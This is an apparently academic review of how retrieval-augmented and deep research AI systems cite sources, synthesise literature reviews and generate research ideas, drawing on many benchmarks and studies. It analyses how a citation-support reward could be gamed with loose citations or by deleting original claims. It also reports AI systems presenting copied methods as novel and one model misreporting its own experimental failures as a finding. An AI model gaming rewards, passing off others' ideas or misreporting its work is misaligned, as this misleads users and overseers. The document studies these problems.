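ln(odds) = (s_A − s_B) + Σ β_k · (x_A,k − x_B,k)

Here *s* is the overall strength of each model, *x* is a feature of the answer, such as its number of citations, and β is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, which means that answers with more citations tended to win.

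For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a β of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had a β of 0.273. If the features are scaled in the usual way, a typical lead in supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.33, and a typical lead in irrelevant ones by about 1.31. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

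Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That is plausible if few voters open the links, but the votes don't prove it, and the researchers describe their analysis as correlational. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of both kinds, so an answer with many irrelevant citations may have won because it was more thorough. A cleaner test would show voters the same answer with different citations, as Li and Aral did. To avoid possible bias from citations, Miroyan's team turned them off when comparing a model with and without search in general chat.

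In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people rate answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat for usefulness, and separately check the citations. Systems with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it rests on only four systems, all from early 2023.

The researchers suggest this happened because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with material that didn't address the question. If so, a model that stays very close to its documents may get better citation scores but worse ratings from users. Shuster and colleagues' raters likewise found most of the retrieval models more accurate but less engaging.

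### How raters' preferences could enter training

Developers often turn votes like these into a reward for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for WebGPT. A reward model learns from the votes to give each answer a score *r*. For a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, the usual loss is

L = −ln σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer much higher.

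If a reward model learned exactly the pattern in the Search Arena votes, an irrelevant citation would raise the reward about 96% as much as a supporting one (0.273 compared with 0.285), and a claim without a citation would add nothing. A language model that couldn't find when Harrow Bridge opened would get almost as much reward for citing a page about the bridge's paint as for searching until it found the date. Since the irrelevant page is easier to find, training could teach the model to cite whatever page it already has. Even if the voters had checked every link, a reward model that is given only the answer, and not the cited pages, often couldn't distinguish irrelevant citations from supporting ones.

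The same process could discourage honest warnings. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral removed the references and highlighted in orange the statements for which they had found conflicting evidence online. In some answers, they also highlighted well-supported statements in green. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than references had raised it. Some of that loss was deserved, because the orange statements were doubtful. But a developer who rewarded trust alone would train the model to add references and leave out the warnings.

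None of the studies cited here shows this happening in a trained model. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their votes, perhaps combined with objective measures such as citation support, but they did not do so. Kim and colleagues suggest that models explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses, which would be a similar effect, but they did not test this. The unsupported citations found in audits are consistent with the idea but could have other causes, such as papers the model couldn't open. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same votes, add a check of the cited pages to the reward for one copy, and compare how many irrelevant citations each produces.

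Developers can also ask raters whether the source supports the answer, as DeepMind did with GopherCite. This makes irrelevant citations less likely to be rewarded, though it takes more work than a simple vote.

### Choosing documents for the reader's decision

Another option is to judge a document by whether it leads the reader to a correct decision. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called CalibRAG to do this. In their example, someone is deciding whether to take melatonin for jet lag. The system searches for documents about melatonin, and a language model writes advice from one of them. The reader also sees a confidence score, the estimated probability that a decision based on this advice will be right.

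Training the part that produces the score required many examples of decisions, so the researchers used a language model in place of a human reader. For each question, they retrieved 20 documents and generated advice from each. The simulated reader made ten decisions from each piece of advice. If seven were right, the training target for that document was 0.7. The scores are meant to be calibrated, so that decisions based on a document scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

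For each new question, CalibRAG scores the 20 retrieved documents and uses the one with the highest score. If that score is below 0.5, it can reword the search and try again. Ordinary retrieval uses the document that best matches the question, which can still lead to a wrong decision.

On HotpotQA, decisions based on CalibRAG's choice of document were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% when GPT-3.5 ranked the documents by relevance. CalibRAG's calibration error (ECE) was 0.106, compared with 0.248 for GPT-3.5's ranking. The calibration comparison is biased toward CalibRAG because Jang and colleagues treated the relevance scores, which weren't meant to measure confidence, as confidence scores. But CalibRAG was also better calibrated than four methods trained to estimate confidence.

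The largest uncertainty is whether human readers would behave like the simulated one. Jang and colleagues crudely represent differences between readers, such as their tolerance for risk, by varying how randomly the language model picks its words. They also instruct the simulated reader to consider the confidence score, while a person might ignore it or be reassured by the mere presence of a source. CalibRAG scores a document before the model writes the advice, so the score can't reflect mistakes the model makes while writing. An experiment like Kim's that showed CalibRAG's scores to some people and hid them from others would test whether the scores improve real decisions.

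## Tests of synthesis in literature reviews

CalibRAG bases each piece of advice on a single document, whereas a literature review draws on dozens. Readers of a review want to know what the studies show together, including where they disagree and why. Several teams have tested whether systems that rely on sources can write such reviews, but most of their scores measure something easier than this kind of synthesis.

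### Three trials that disagree

Suppose three trials test whether a daily iron tablet reduces fatigue, measured on a 100-point scale. The first recruited people with low iron, and the tablet reduced their fatigue by 10 points more than a placebo did. The second recruited people with normal iron and found no difference. The third recruited members of the general public, a fifth of whom had low iron, and found a difference of 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

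The simplest review lists the three trials' findings, with a citation for each, but doesn't say whether iron tablets reduce fatigue. Another review counts the results and concludes that the tablets don't reduce fatigue, because two of the three trials found no clear benefit. That is wrong for people with low iron, who probably have the most reason to ask.

A reviewer who reconciles the trials notices that their populations differ. If the tablet reduces fatigue by 10 points in people with low iron and does nothing for anyone else, the average effect in the third trial should be

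0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points

which is exactly what it found. A single explanation now fits all three results. It is still a hypothesis, because the trials may also differ in dose or length, and a careful reviewer would add that caveat.

A sentence-by-sentence citation check gives the list the top score, because each trial reports its own result. The majority count can also pass if its conclusion cites only the second and third trials, since neither reports a clear benefit. The reconciliation scores worst. No trial reports that the benefit depends on iron levels, so a judge that compares the sentence with one source at a time will mark it as unsupported by all three. A judge that reads the trials together might accept it, but a strict one could still object that they don't prove it. The check can reward the facts used in a reconciliation, but not the inference that connects them.

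### OpenScholar and its comparison with experts

The best-known test of generated literature reviews is in *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in February 2026. The paper's system answers research questions using 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words.

For each question, a retriever trained on scientific text picks the 100 closest passages. The system adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, a public index of research, and from a web search limited to academic sites. If a paper from the web search is not open access, the system uses only its abstract. A second model, the reranker, then reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The system also favors highly cited papers and takes at most three passages from each paper. For questions that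 need several papers, the system gives the top ten passages to the language model.

The model drafts an answer with numbered citations, then writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that it covers only one type of task and needs results from others. If something is missing, the system searches again, and the model revises the draft one comment at a time. Finally, the model looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. This last step could encourage the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described. If the model had worked out the explanation for the iron trials, it would have to find a passage to cite for it.

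Asai and colleagues ran this process with GPT-4o and with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they had trained for it. They made the scientific training examples by running the process with a larger Llama model and keeping its drafts, comments and revisions.

ScholarQABench is a test with 2,967 questions written by experts. For 100 computer science questions, experts listed what a good answer should contain, and these items determine 60% of the "correctness" score. The other 40% depends on general features such as length and citations. For another 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, experts wrote full answers, spending an average of 56 minutes on each.

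Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 78.7% of its references in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine, while the untrained Llama 3.1 8B invented 92.1% and 97.6%. OpenScholar's trained model invented none, which is expected because it cites numbered passages from its own search. On the computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 45.0 for correctness from memory, 52.4 with ordinary retrieval and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar process.

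Sixteen experts then compared the systems' answers with the ones written by other experts.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer (%) | Tie (%) | Expert's answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9 | 13.8 | 54.2 |
| OpenScholar with trained Llama 8B | 50.8 | 12.3 | 36.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 |

The answers from OpenScholar's two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts' answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. Length doesn't seem to explain the preference for OpenScholar's answers. When Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o answers to about 333 words, the experts still preferred them or declared a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

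Experts often preferred OpenScholar's answer to one that a colleague had spent an hour writing, but this is weaker evidence about synthesis because an answer could win the comparison by listing more studies. In a sample of 59 written explanations of their choices, the experts most often mentioned coverage (29%), followed by relevance (23%), organization (12%) and citations (9%). Asai and colleagues did not count how often the experts mentioned the handling of conflicting studies. They acknowledge that the experts, who spent about five minutes on each comparison, may have judged the writing more than the facts. They do not claim that systems like OpenScholar can fully automate synthesis.

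The earlier *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder claim for PaperQA2, a system built at the nonprofit FutureHouse. The claim rests partly on WikiCrow, a version that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Human evaluators found these more accurate than the existing articles written by people. But an article can be accurate in every sentence without weighing any evidence, so this result again doesn't show much about whether the system can reconcile conflicting studies. Another version, ContraCrow, looks for contradictions between papers. That task is more relevant, since a reviewer has to notice that the iron trials disagree before explaining why.

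On the computer science questions in ScholarQABench, PaperQA2 scored 45.6 and OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the press release for the published paper, reports the same 5.5-point lead. But Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2 without the licensed papers that its developers could use, so the score may understate PaperQA2's ability.

### Scores for coverage and scores for analysis

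Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, gave systems the abstracts of 63 recent computer science papers and had them write each paper's related-work section, which describes earlier research. They measured synthesis by organization and coverage. Organization is how often a judge model chooses the system's section over the paper's own. Coverage is the share of the essential facts in the paper's own section that also appear in the system's.

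OpenAI's deep research system won 85.7% of the comparisons on organization but covered only 39.2% of the facts. The organization score calls for some caution because the judge model agreed with human experts 71% of the time. That check may also rest on very few comparisons, since every percentage in it is a multiple of one seventh.

No system scored above 31% when Patel and colleagues combined their seven measures. They used a geometric mean, which a single very low score drags down. One measure compares the citation counts of the system's sources with those of the human author's sources, and most systems scored around 1% on it. Without that measure, the researchers' own system, running on GPT-4.1 and Claude, would rise from 28.6% to about 51%. The low combined scores therefore reflect the choice of less-cited papers as much as poor synthesis.

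A more useful experiment separates search from writing. With its own search, the same system covered 30.7% of the essential facts. When Patel and colleagues gave it the important papers that the human author had cited, it covered 52.8%, so perfect search removed about a third of the shortfall. Poor synthesis does not explain all of the rest, because the human section scores 100% by definition and another expert would have chosen somewhat different facts. In both conditions, 94% of citations supported their sentence, so a citation check would not have detected the improvement.

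Coverage scores still don't measure how well a system weighs evidence, since a list could earn a perfect score. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored the reasoning separately. Experts turned 50 very hard exam questions into requests for reports and listed what an adequate report on each should cover. GPT-5.2 graded the reports from 1 to 10 using these lists and 101 fixed criteria, and a separate program checked claims against their sources. The table compares reports by the same models without and with web search.

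| Model | Analytical soundness | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 → 4.44 | 1.14 → 5.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 → 5.14 | 2.27 → 6.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.21 → 6.05 | 2.11 → 5.57 |

With search, all three models' claims were much better sourced, but their analysis was worse. The deep research versions of Qwen and Claude scored 4.80 and 5.31 on analysis, slightly higher than the versions with ordinary search but still lower than the same models without search. Han and colleagues suggest that outside material can make the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument less clear.

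The drop for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be noise. The tasks may also favor memory, because they began as exam questions. A strong model can partly reason through such questions without looking anything up, which it could not do for the results of three iron trials. But the drop for the other two models is larger, and it is hard to attribute to the judge, because the same judge graded both versions of each model.

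The deep research systems did particularly badly at stating the scope of their reports, including what they left out and what they assumed. This matters when studies conflict, because a reviewer who doesn't specify which people a finding applies to can easily end up with the majority conclusion on iron tablets.

DEER's source check also goes a step beyond the usual one. If a sentence depends on earlier sentences, it inherits their citations:

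V(s_i) = C(s_i) ∪ ⋃ C(s_k), for every k in R(s_i)

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of citations attached to sentence *s*, *R*(*s_i*) is the set of earlier sentences that sentence *i* depends on, and *V*(*s_i*) is the set of sources to check for sentence *i*. An uncited sentence that reconciled the iron trials would inherit all three citations, so the program would check the right sources, but it would still mark the sentence as unsupported if those sources didn't back it directly.

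For *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) turned articles written by experts into 132 research tasks with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, sorted into information recall, analysis and presentation. In January 2026, even the strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria. The older DeepResearch Bench, whose citation check was discussed with the audits, instead compares each report with one that Gemini wrote in April 2025, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026).

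Newer systems have passed that mark. Yan, Xu and colleagues report that their system, DuMate-DeepResearch, met 61.95% of the criteria and ranked first in both recall and analysis. The leaderboard on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page has a top score of 56.1%, but it uses a slightly smaller set of tasks and criteria, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mercor forbids systems to consult the article behind each task, but they might still copy the same conclusion from another article, and that would count as analysis. A system would also get no credit for a sound conclusion that the expert hadn't thought of.

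Other tests have had similar trouble measuring whether an argument is good. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has a separate category for synthesis. Leading systems met less than 68% of its criteria overall, mainly because they missed unstated context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved. *RubricAtlas* (2026) checks whether a report contains the kinds of analysis that experts usually include, but its score excludes the validity of the arguments because its rules for judging validity need more testing. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures only how broadly and deeply a report covers its subject. The best of the 16 systems tested in October scored 57.04%.

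### Expert reactions to a generated review

Experts who read a whole review can notice problems that these criteria miss. For *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) asked four AI tools in early 2025 for a review article on oculomics, the study of how signs in the eye relate to diseases elsewhere in the body and a field the researchers knew well. Only OpenAI's deep research tool produced something good enough to assess formally, and the researchers gave its reviews, unedited, to expert and non-expert readers.

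The non-experts struggled to tell the text from an ordinary review. The experts found it mostly sound, apart from some invented references and factual errors, such as descriptions of trials that never took place. But one expert wanted a "less summarising review and more synthesis and critical appraisal". Another complained that the text mostly paraphrased earlier articles and offered no new insights or directions for research.

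Both reviewers qualified their criticism. The first added that most published narrative reviews also lack critical appraisal and are not as good as this one. The second called the lack of synthesis a very human fault. So the experts were comparing the tool with a good review, and it did well by the standard of an average one. The evidence is thin because it covers one topic and tools that are now old, and Ong and colleagues do not report how many people read the reviews.

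They noticed two behaviors that could explain the complaint. The tools sometimes paraphrased existing reviews instead of reading the original studies, and they tended to favor mainstream, frequently cited ideas. In the iron example, a tool might find an older review that had counted the trials and repeat its conclusion. Every citation would be accurate, but the tool would have missed the difference between the populations.

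### Whether retrieval improves synthesis or flattens it

There is a strong case that retrieval improves synthesis. A reviewer can't reconcile studies without knowing about them, and a model's memory is least reliable for obscure ones, such as a trial that found little effect. In the OpenScholar comparison, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 32% to 70% when it was given papers. Giving Patel and colleagues' system better papers also made its reviews more complete. Even a plain list of studies can help a reader who plans to weigh the evidence personally. Tay argues that this is the best use of academic deep research tools. He values them as a map of an unfamiliar field, but he wouldn't paste their text into his own work because he writes a literature review to lead up to his own research question.

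The case that retrieval weakens synthesis is also strong. The models in DEER reasoned better in reports they wrote without search. Ong's reviewers wanted appraisal but mostly got paraphrase. In the audit by Hirsch and colleagues, one search system made far more mistakes when it combined pages than when it copied from a single page. And if developers reward a model for having a citation that supports each sentence, training could favor the list of iron trials over the explanation.

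These findings are compatible because most of the gains are in coverage and most of the losses are in reasoning, so a report can include more of the relevant studies but analyze them less well. Which effect matters more probably depends on the question. Retrieval should help most when the answer is scattered across papers the model hasn't memorized, and least when the model has memorized the facts and the task is mainly to reason about them.

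### Four possible causes

If these systems' reviews summarize studies more than they weigh them, training the systems to defer to sources is only one possible reason. The most relevant training comparison is in OpenScholar, where the small model scored 51.3 for correctness and 47.9 for citations with special training, and 49.4 and 42.3 without it. With the training, the model still performed well when given up to 20 passages, but without it, performance fell after ten. Training a model to write from sources can therefore help it use more of them. However, this training did not specifically teach the model to follow a document that contradicts its memory, and the correctness score doesn't measure how well the model weighs evidence.

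DEER tested the same models with and without search, but this comparison doesn't rule out deference as the cause of the drop in analysis with search. A learned habit of following documents would appear only when there were documents to follow, so the drop could come from that habit or from having more text to handle.

Shallow search is a second possible cause, and the experiment with the human authors' papers shows that it accounts for some of the missing facts. Paywalls are a third possible cause. Ong and colleagues found that the tools couldn't read paywalled articles, and OpenScholar uses no licensed papers. An abstract might omit that a fifth of a trial's participants had low iron, and no reviewer could explain the results without that detail. Paywalls probably don't explain the low coverage in DeepScholar-Bench, though, because Patel and colleagues limited the main test to a free archive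 of papers.

The models may also not be good enough at this kind of reasoning. Even without search, no model in DEER scored above 6.21 out of 10 for analysis. Ability clearly matters for coverage. Given the same papers, Patel and colleagues' system covered 52.8% of the essential facts with GPT-4.1 and Claude, but 35.0% with the weaker Llama 4. If ability is the main limit, newer models should improve even if developers don't change how they train them to use sources. The rising scores on DeepResearch Bench II fit that prediction, but better search could also explain them.

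A direct test would take two copies of a model and train only one to defer to documents. Both would receive the same sets of conflicting studies, once as abstracts and once as full papers, so that neither search nor paywalls could affect the comparison. Graders would then record whether each copy listed the findings, counted them or explained the conflict. If the copy trained to defer listed findings more often and explained conflicts less often than the other, even with the full papers, that would be good evidence that deference weakens synthesis.

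## Requests for original work that are answered with a literature review

In the tests above, the user wanted a review. Other users want original work, such as a new analysis or hypothesis, and sometimes get a review anyway. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes one case in *The shallowness of Deep Research*. He tried OpenAI's deep research system in early 2025, a few days after ChatGPT Plus subscribers gained access to it.

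He wanted to see how antibodies against one coronavirus variant change in the months after vaccination. He asked for plots and the raw measurements from every available study, in spreadsheets with a standard format. The data come in different formats from study to study, and combining them takes his group a long time. When the system asked which measure of antibody strength to extract, he told it to use its scientific judgment.

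Kucharski got a sparse table and a long written summary. He knew that his own group's paper from the year before came with hundreds of suitable measurements, which made it an obvious place to start. He thought the summary was an acceptable overview of a few papers, but it was not what he had asked for.

This was one request to an early product, and Kucharski could not see why it failed. The system may have been unable to open the datasets, or OpenAI may have trained it mainly to write reports. Newer models can do more. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for original academic research and got something interesting and useful.

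### How a citation reward could favor a review

A developer could also cause this problem by rewarding citations. Suppose a user gives a model the three iron trials and asks for a new hypothesis that explains them. The model writes ten claims. Seven describe the trials, each with a citation that supports it. The other three are the model's own:

- The tablet reduces fatigue only in people with low iron.
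- The small effect in the third trial came entirely from the fifth of its participants who had low iron.
- A new analysis of that trial would find a benefit of about 10 points in those participants and none in the rest.

If the reward is the share of claims that a cited source supports, an answer with seven supported claims and three uncited claims of the model's own scores 7/10. The model can raise its score to 7/7 by deleting its own claims. It can also attach a loosely related citation to each of them, which raises the average score to 8.5/10 if such citations pass the check half the time.

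| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own claims without citations | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Own claims with loose citations | 10 | 8.5 on average | 0.85 |
| Own claims deleted | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |

The user asked for a hypothesis, but the highest-scoring answer is a literature review without one. The three scores average 0.85, so reinforcement learning that favors above-average answers would promote the review and discourage the answer that states the hypothesis openly.

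The percentage-based reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* likewise made a model's answers blander, though that model answered from memory and cited nothing.

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for insight:

reward = support + *w* · insight

Here *support* is the score in the table, *insight* is the share of the requested original points that a grader finds in the answer and judges sound, and *w* is the weight the developer gives to insight. If the grader accepts all three of the model's claims, the open answer scores 0.7 + *w*. The review still scores 1, so the open answer scores higher when *w* is more than 0.3.

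But the answer with loose citations contains the same three claims, so it scores 0.85 + *w* and beats the open answer at any weight. The insight reward stops the model from deleting its ideas but still encourages it to present them as sourced facts. A developer could fix this by leaving claims out of the support score when the model labels them as its own. The open answer would then score 1 + *w*, the highest of the three. A grader would have to check the labels, since a model could otherwise label any doubtful fact as its own inference.

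Open recipes for training models to write cited reports, such as *DR Tulu*, grade the reports with rubrics, so they reward insight only when a rubric includes a criterion for it. The recipes that directly reward insight come from research on generating ideas.

### Training models to find a gap

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to turn a set of papers into a research idea. For each of about 14,000 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, a language model identified the five to seven earlier works that had shaped the paper's main idea and described what each had contributed. The language model then wrote criteria that an idea built on those works should meet.

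One of the papers is about training a model across many computers when some may send faulty data. Existing methods limit extreme values with a fixed threshold, which can weaken their guarantees. Two criteria are whether the idea identifies a mismatch between theory and practice and whether it proposes a threshold that adapts to the share of faulty computers.

During training, the model sees only the titles and abstracts of the earlier works. It has to describe an unsolved problem and a plan for solving it. GPT-5.4-mini then checks the proposal, and the reward is

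*r* = criteria met / total criteria

minus a penalty if the format is wrong. A summary of the input papers would earn little, because the criteria ask for a gap in those papers and a way to fill it.

Chen and colleagues tested the models on 924 papers accepted at a 2026 machine learning conference. The table shows the percentage of criteria met. The middle column gives results for the model that learned from example proposals GPT-5.4-mini had written with access to the criteria.

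| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 48.7 | 54.2 |

In blind comparisons, human experts also preferred proposals from the trained versions of Qwen3-8B more than 75% of the time. Models trained only on natural science papers improved on the machine learning test too, which suggests they learned something general about finding gaps.

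Chen and colleagues then let the model retrieve passages from the full papers. This raised the best Qwen3-8B score only from 24.6% to 25.6%. But a judge model preferred the proposals with retrieval about three quarters of the time, so the researchers read 100 pairs to find out why. The passages added details such as experimental settings and baselines but rarely changed the problem or the direction of the idea. In this experiment, the quality of a proposal's central idea depended mostly on training.

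A serious limitation of the reward is that its criteria come from one published paper, so a model scores highest by arriving at that paper's idea, and an equally good but different idea would fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several papers that build on the same earlier works.

In a small test, the system received only a broad topic and found its own papers. Three researchers rated its proposals higher than the untrained model's for use of the literature (3.9 compared with 2.8 out of 5) and for novelty (3.5 compared with 3.1). The test covered six topics, and it can't separate the effects of training and retrieval because it changed both together. The results still suggest that a model can make better use of papers without becoming less original.

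### How retrieved papers shape new ideas

The best controlled evidence on retrieval and originality comes from *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* by Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who asked ten open models for research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. In one condition, the model saw only the topic. In the other five, it also saw the titles and abstracts of eight papers, chosen by a different retrieval method in each condition, such as picking the papers closest to the topic or the most cited ones.

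Each method supplied ten sets of eight papers per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from every set. Each model also wrote 50 ideas per topic without any papers, for a total of 45,000 ideas.

To measure how varied the ideas were, the researchers converted each one into a vector *z* of length 1 and averaged the distance over all pairs:

D = average of (1 − z_i · z_j)

This is 0 if all the ideas have the same vector and grows as they become less alike.

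The main comparison used four models from 2025 and papers from 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the papers in training. With all five methods, ideas from the same eight papers were less varied than ideas from the topic alone, by 5.6% to 17.9%. But across all ten sets combined, four of the methods made the ideas more varied, by 10.2% to 18.1%. The fifth method, which follows chains of citations, made almost no difference, and its ten sets were the most alike.

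So drawing on a single set of papers narrows the range of a model's ideas, and different papers lead it to different ideas. A user who asks a research system for several ideas from one search will probably get similar ones. Repeating the request with different papers should add more variety than asking for more ideas from the same papers.

The benefit of pooling may be shrinking. In the 2026 models from the same four families, the pooled ideas were on average slightly less varied with retrieval than without it, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas on their own. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, four of the methods still increased variety, but only by 2.5% to 5.9%.

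Retrieval hardly changed the average quality of the ideas. On a ten-point scale, ideas from the topic alone averaged 5.83, and the five retrieval methods averaged between 5.72 and 5.91. Ideas based on papers scored a little higher for significance and lower for feasibility. Novelty compared with the wider literature also changed little, though this measure covered only one idea per model, topic and condition.

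The quality scores are weak evidence because they come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that agreed poorly with people. Three PhD students rated 20 of the ideas, and their average rating correlated with the model's score at 0.307, which could easily happen by chance with so few ideas. The students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.501.

For novelty compared with the wider literature, the judge's correlation with the students was higher, at 0.504. But the students barely agreed among themselves (0.143), so it isn't clear what the higher correlation means. The findings on variety don't depend on any judge, but they may count two ideas as different when only the wording differs.

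### Tracing an idea to a paper

Wang and colleagues also estimated which of the eight papers had influenced each idea. They removed one paper from the input and had the model score the text of the same idea again, without rewriting it. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If removing a paper changes these probabilities a lot, the paper probably mattered for that part of the idea. The score for paper *k* is

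A_k = average over positions *j* of JS(π_j, π_j without paper *k*)

where π_j is the set of probabilities at position *j*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers calculated this separately for the idea's motivation, core idea, approach and test plan, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 100% for each part.

In one example, a paper on language models and linguistic theory accounted for 69.5% of the influence on the motivation. A second paper, on breaking down a model's internal activity, accounted for 69.6% of the influence on the core idea and 84.8% on the approach.

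That pattern was typical. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two papers came first across the four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper came first in all four. If the leading paper for each part were picked at random from the eight, only about 10% of ideas would have one or two leading papers. Some concentration is to be expected, though, because the parts of an idea belong together.

The most influential paper does not always dominate, however. In another example, the top two papers had 36.73% and 36.63% of the influence. When the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever one came first in the input still received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, while an equal share would be 12.5%. Some of a paper's apparent influence therefore comes from its position rather than its content.

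People also find it hard to trace where an idea came from. The method's scores correlated more strongly with human judgments (0.454) than those judgments did with one another (0.360).

### Research agents that stay close to their starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested agents that could search for more papers, unlike the models in that experiment. They combined five ways of generating ideas with five language models, gave the agents sets of five papers from 155 research areas, and collected 219,655 ideas. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before".

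Tang and Yang measured how far each idea was from the average of its five starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for the agents' ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. Of the agents' ideas, 90.4% had a new method, but only 10.5% had a research question that was absent from the starting papers.

The gap in distance probably overstates how much more adventurous the human authors were than the agents. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers in passing and be about something else, which puts it far from their average, whereas an agent is given all five and told to build on them.

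The comparison among the agents is more informative about retrieval. The one system that couldn't search stayed closest to its starting papers, with an average distance of 0.265. The four that could search averaged between 0.313 and 0.382. If searching tied a model to its sources, one would expect the opposite, although the systems also differed in other ways, such as whether they revised their ideas. The result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that new papers lead a model to different ideas.

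The more distant ideas didn't match later research any better. Tang and Yang listed the most common keywords in each field's papers from the following year and checked how many appeared in the agents' ideas. The system without search covered 33.1% of the keywords, and the best system with search covered 32.8%.

### Existing ideas presented as new

A model asked for something original can also return an existing idea without saying where it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the proposals for the experiment, using papers from an academic search engine. The other 14 documents were examples that earlier projects had chosen to show what their systems could do.

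The experts judged that 18 of the 50 proposals had copied or heavily borrowed their method from one to three existing papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to those papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the cases, or 24% of all the proposals. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that matched the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and the rest of its method matched that paper's step by step. Reviewers in an earlier study by Si and colleagues had rated that proposal for novelty and feasibility without noticing the overlap.

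Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism, which may have led the experts to see too much of it. In four cases the original authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points out of five. Having the original authors confirm the findings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since researchers may be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The experts also didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so it is unclear whether 24% is unusually high.

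Automatic checks missed much of the copying. To test them, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognized about 89% of the copies when shown each one beside its source. When the models had to search for the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3% and GPT-4o caught 68.5%. On a sample of 36 copies, OpenScholar and the plagiarism service Turnitin caught none. Any novelty score that depends on a search, including Wang and colleagues' score, may therefore be too generous.

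Even an agent that responds to a request for research with an actual study may be testing someone else's idea. Three of the 12 confirmed cases were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes its own code, tests its ideas and reports the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

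Unlike a disguised copy, a literature review lets the reader see whose ideas it contains. Training a model to credit its sources could make it produce more reviews and fewer copies. Neither gives users the new work they wanted, but a review is less likely to mislead them.

### Reuse without retrieval

Models also reuse existing work when they can't look anything up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialized chip and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique from a paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

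After an adjustment for its slower method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models presented their methods as new and barely mentioned earlier work, although their written reasoning showed that they had built on it.

The models had no documents to defer to, so this reuse came from parametric knowledge. It suggests that a model may fall back on existing ideas simply because new ones that work are hard to find. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, didn't match its result, so carrying out an idea was a problem too.

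*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar problem in Epoch's own work. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish, so 22% of runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

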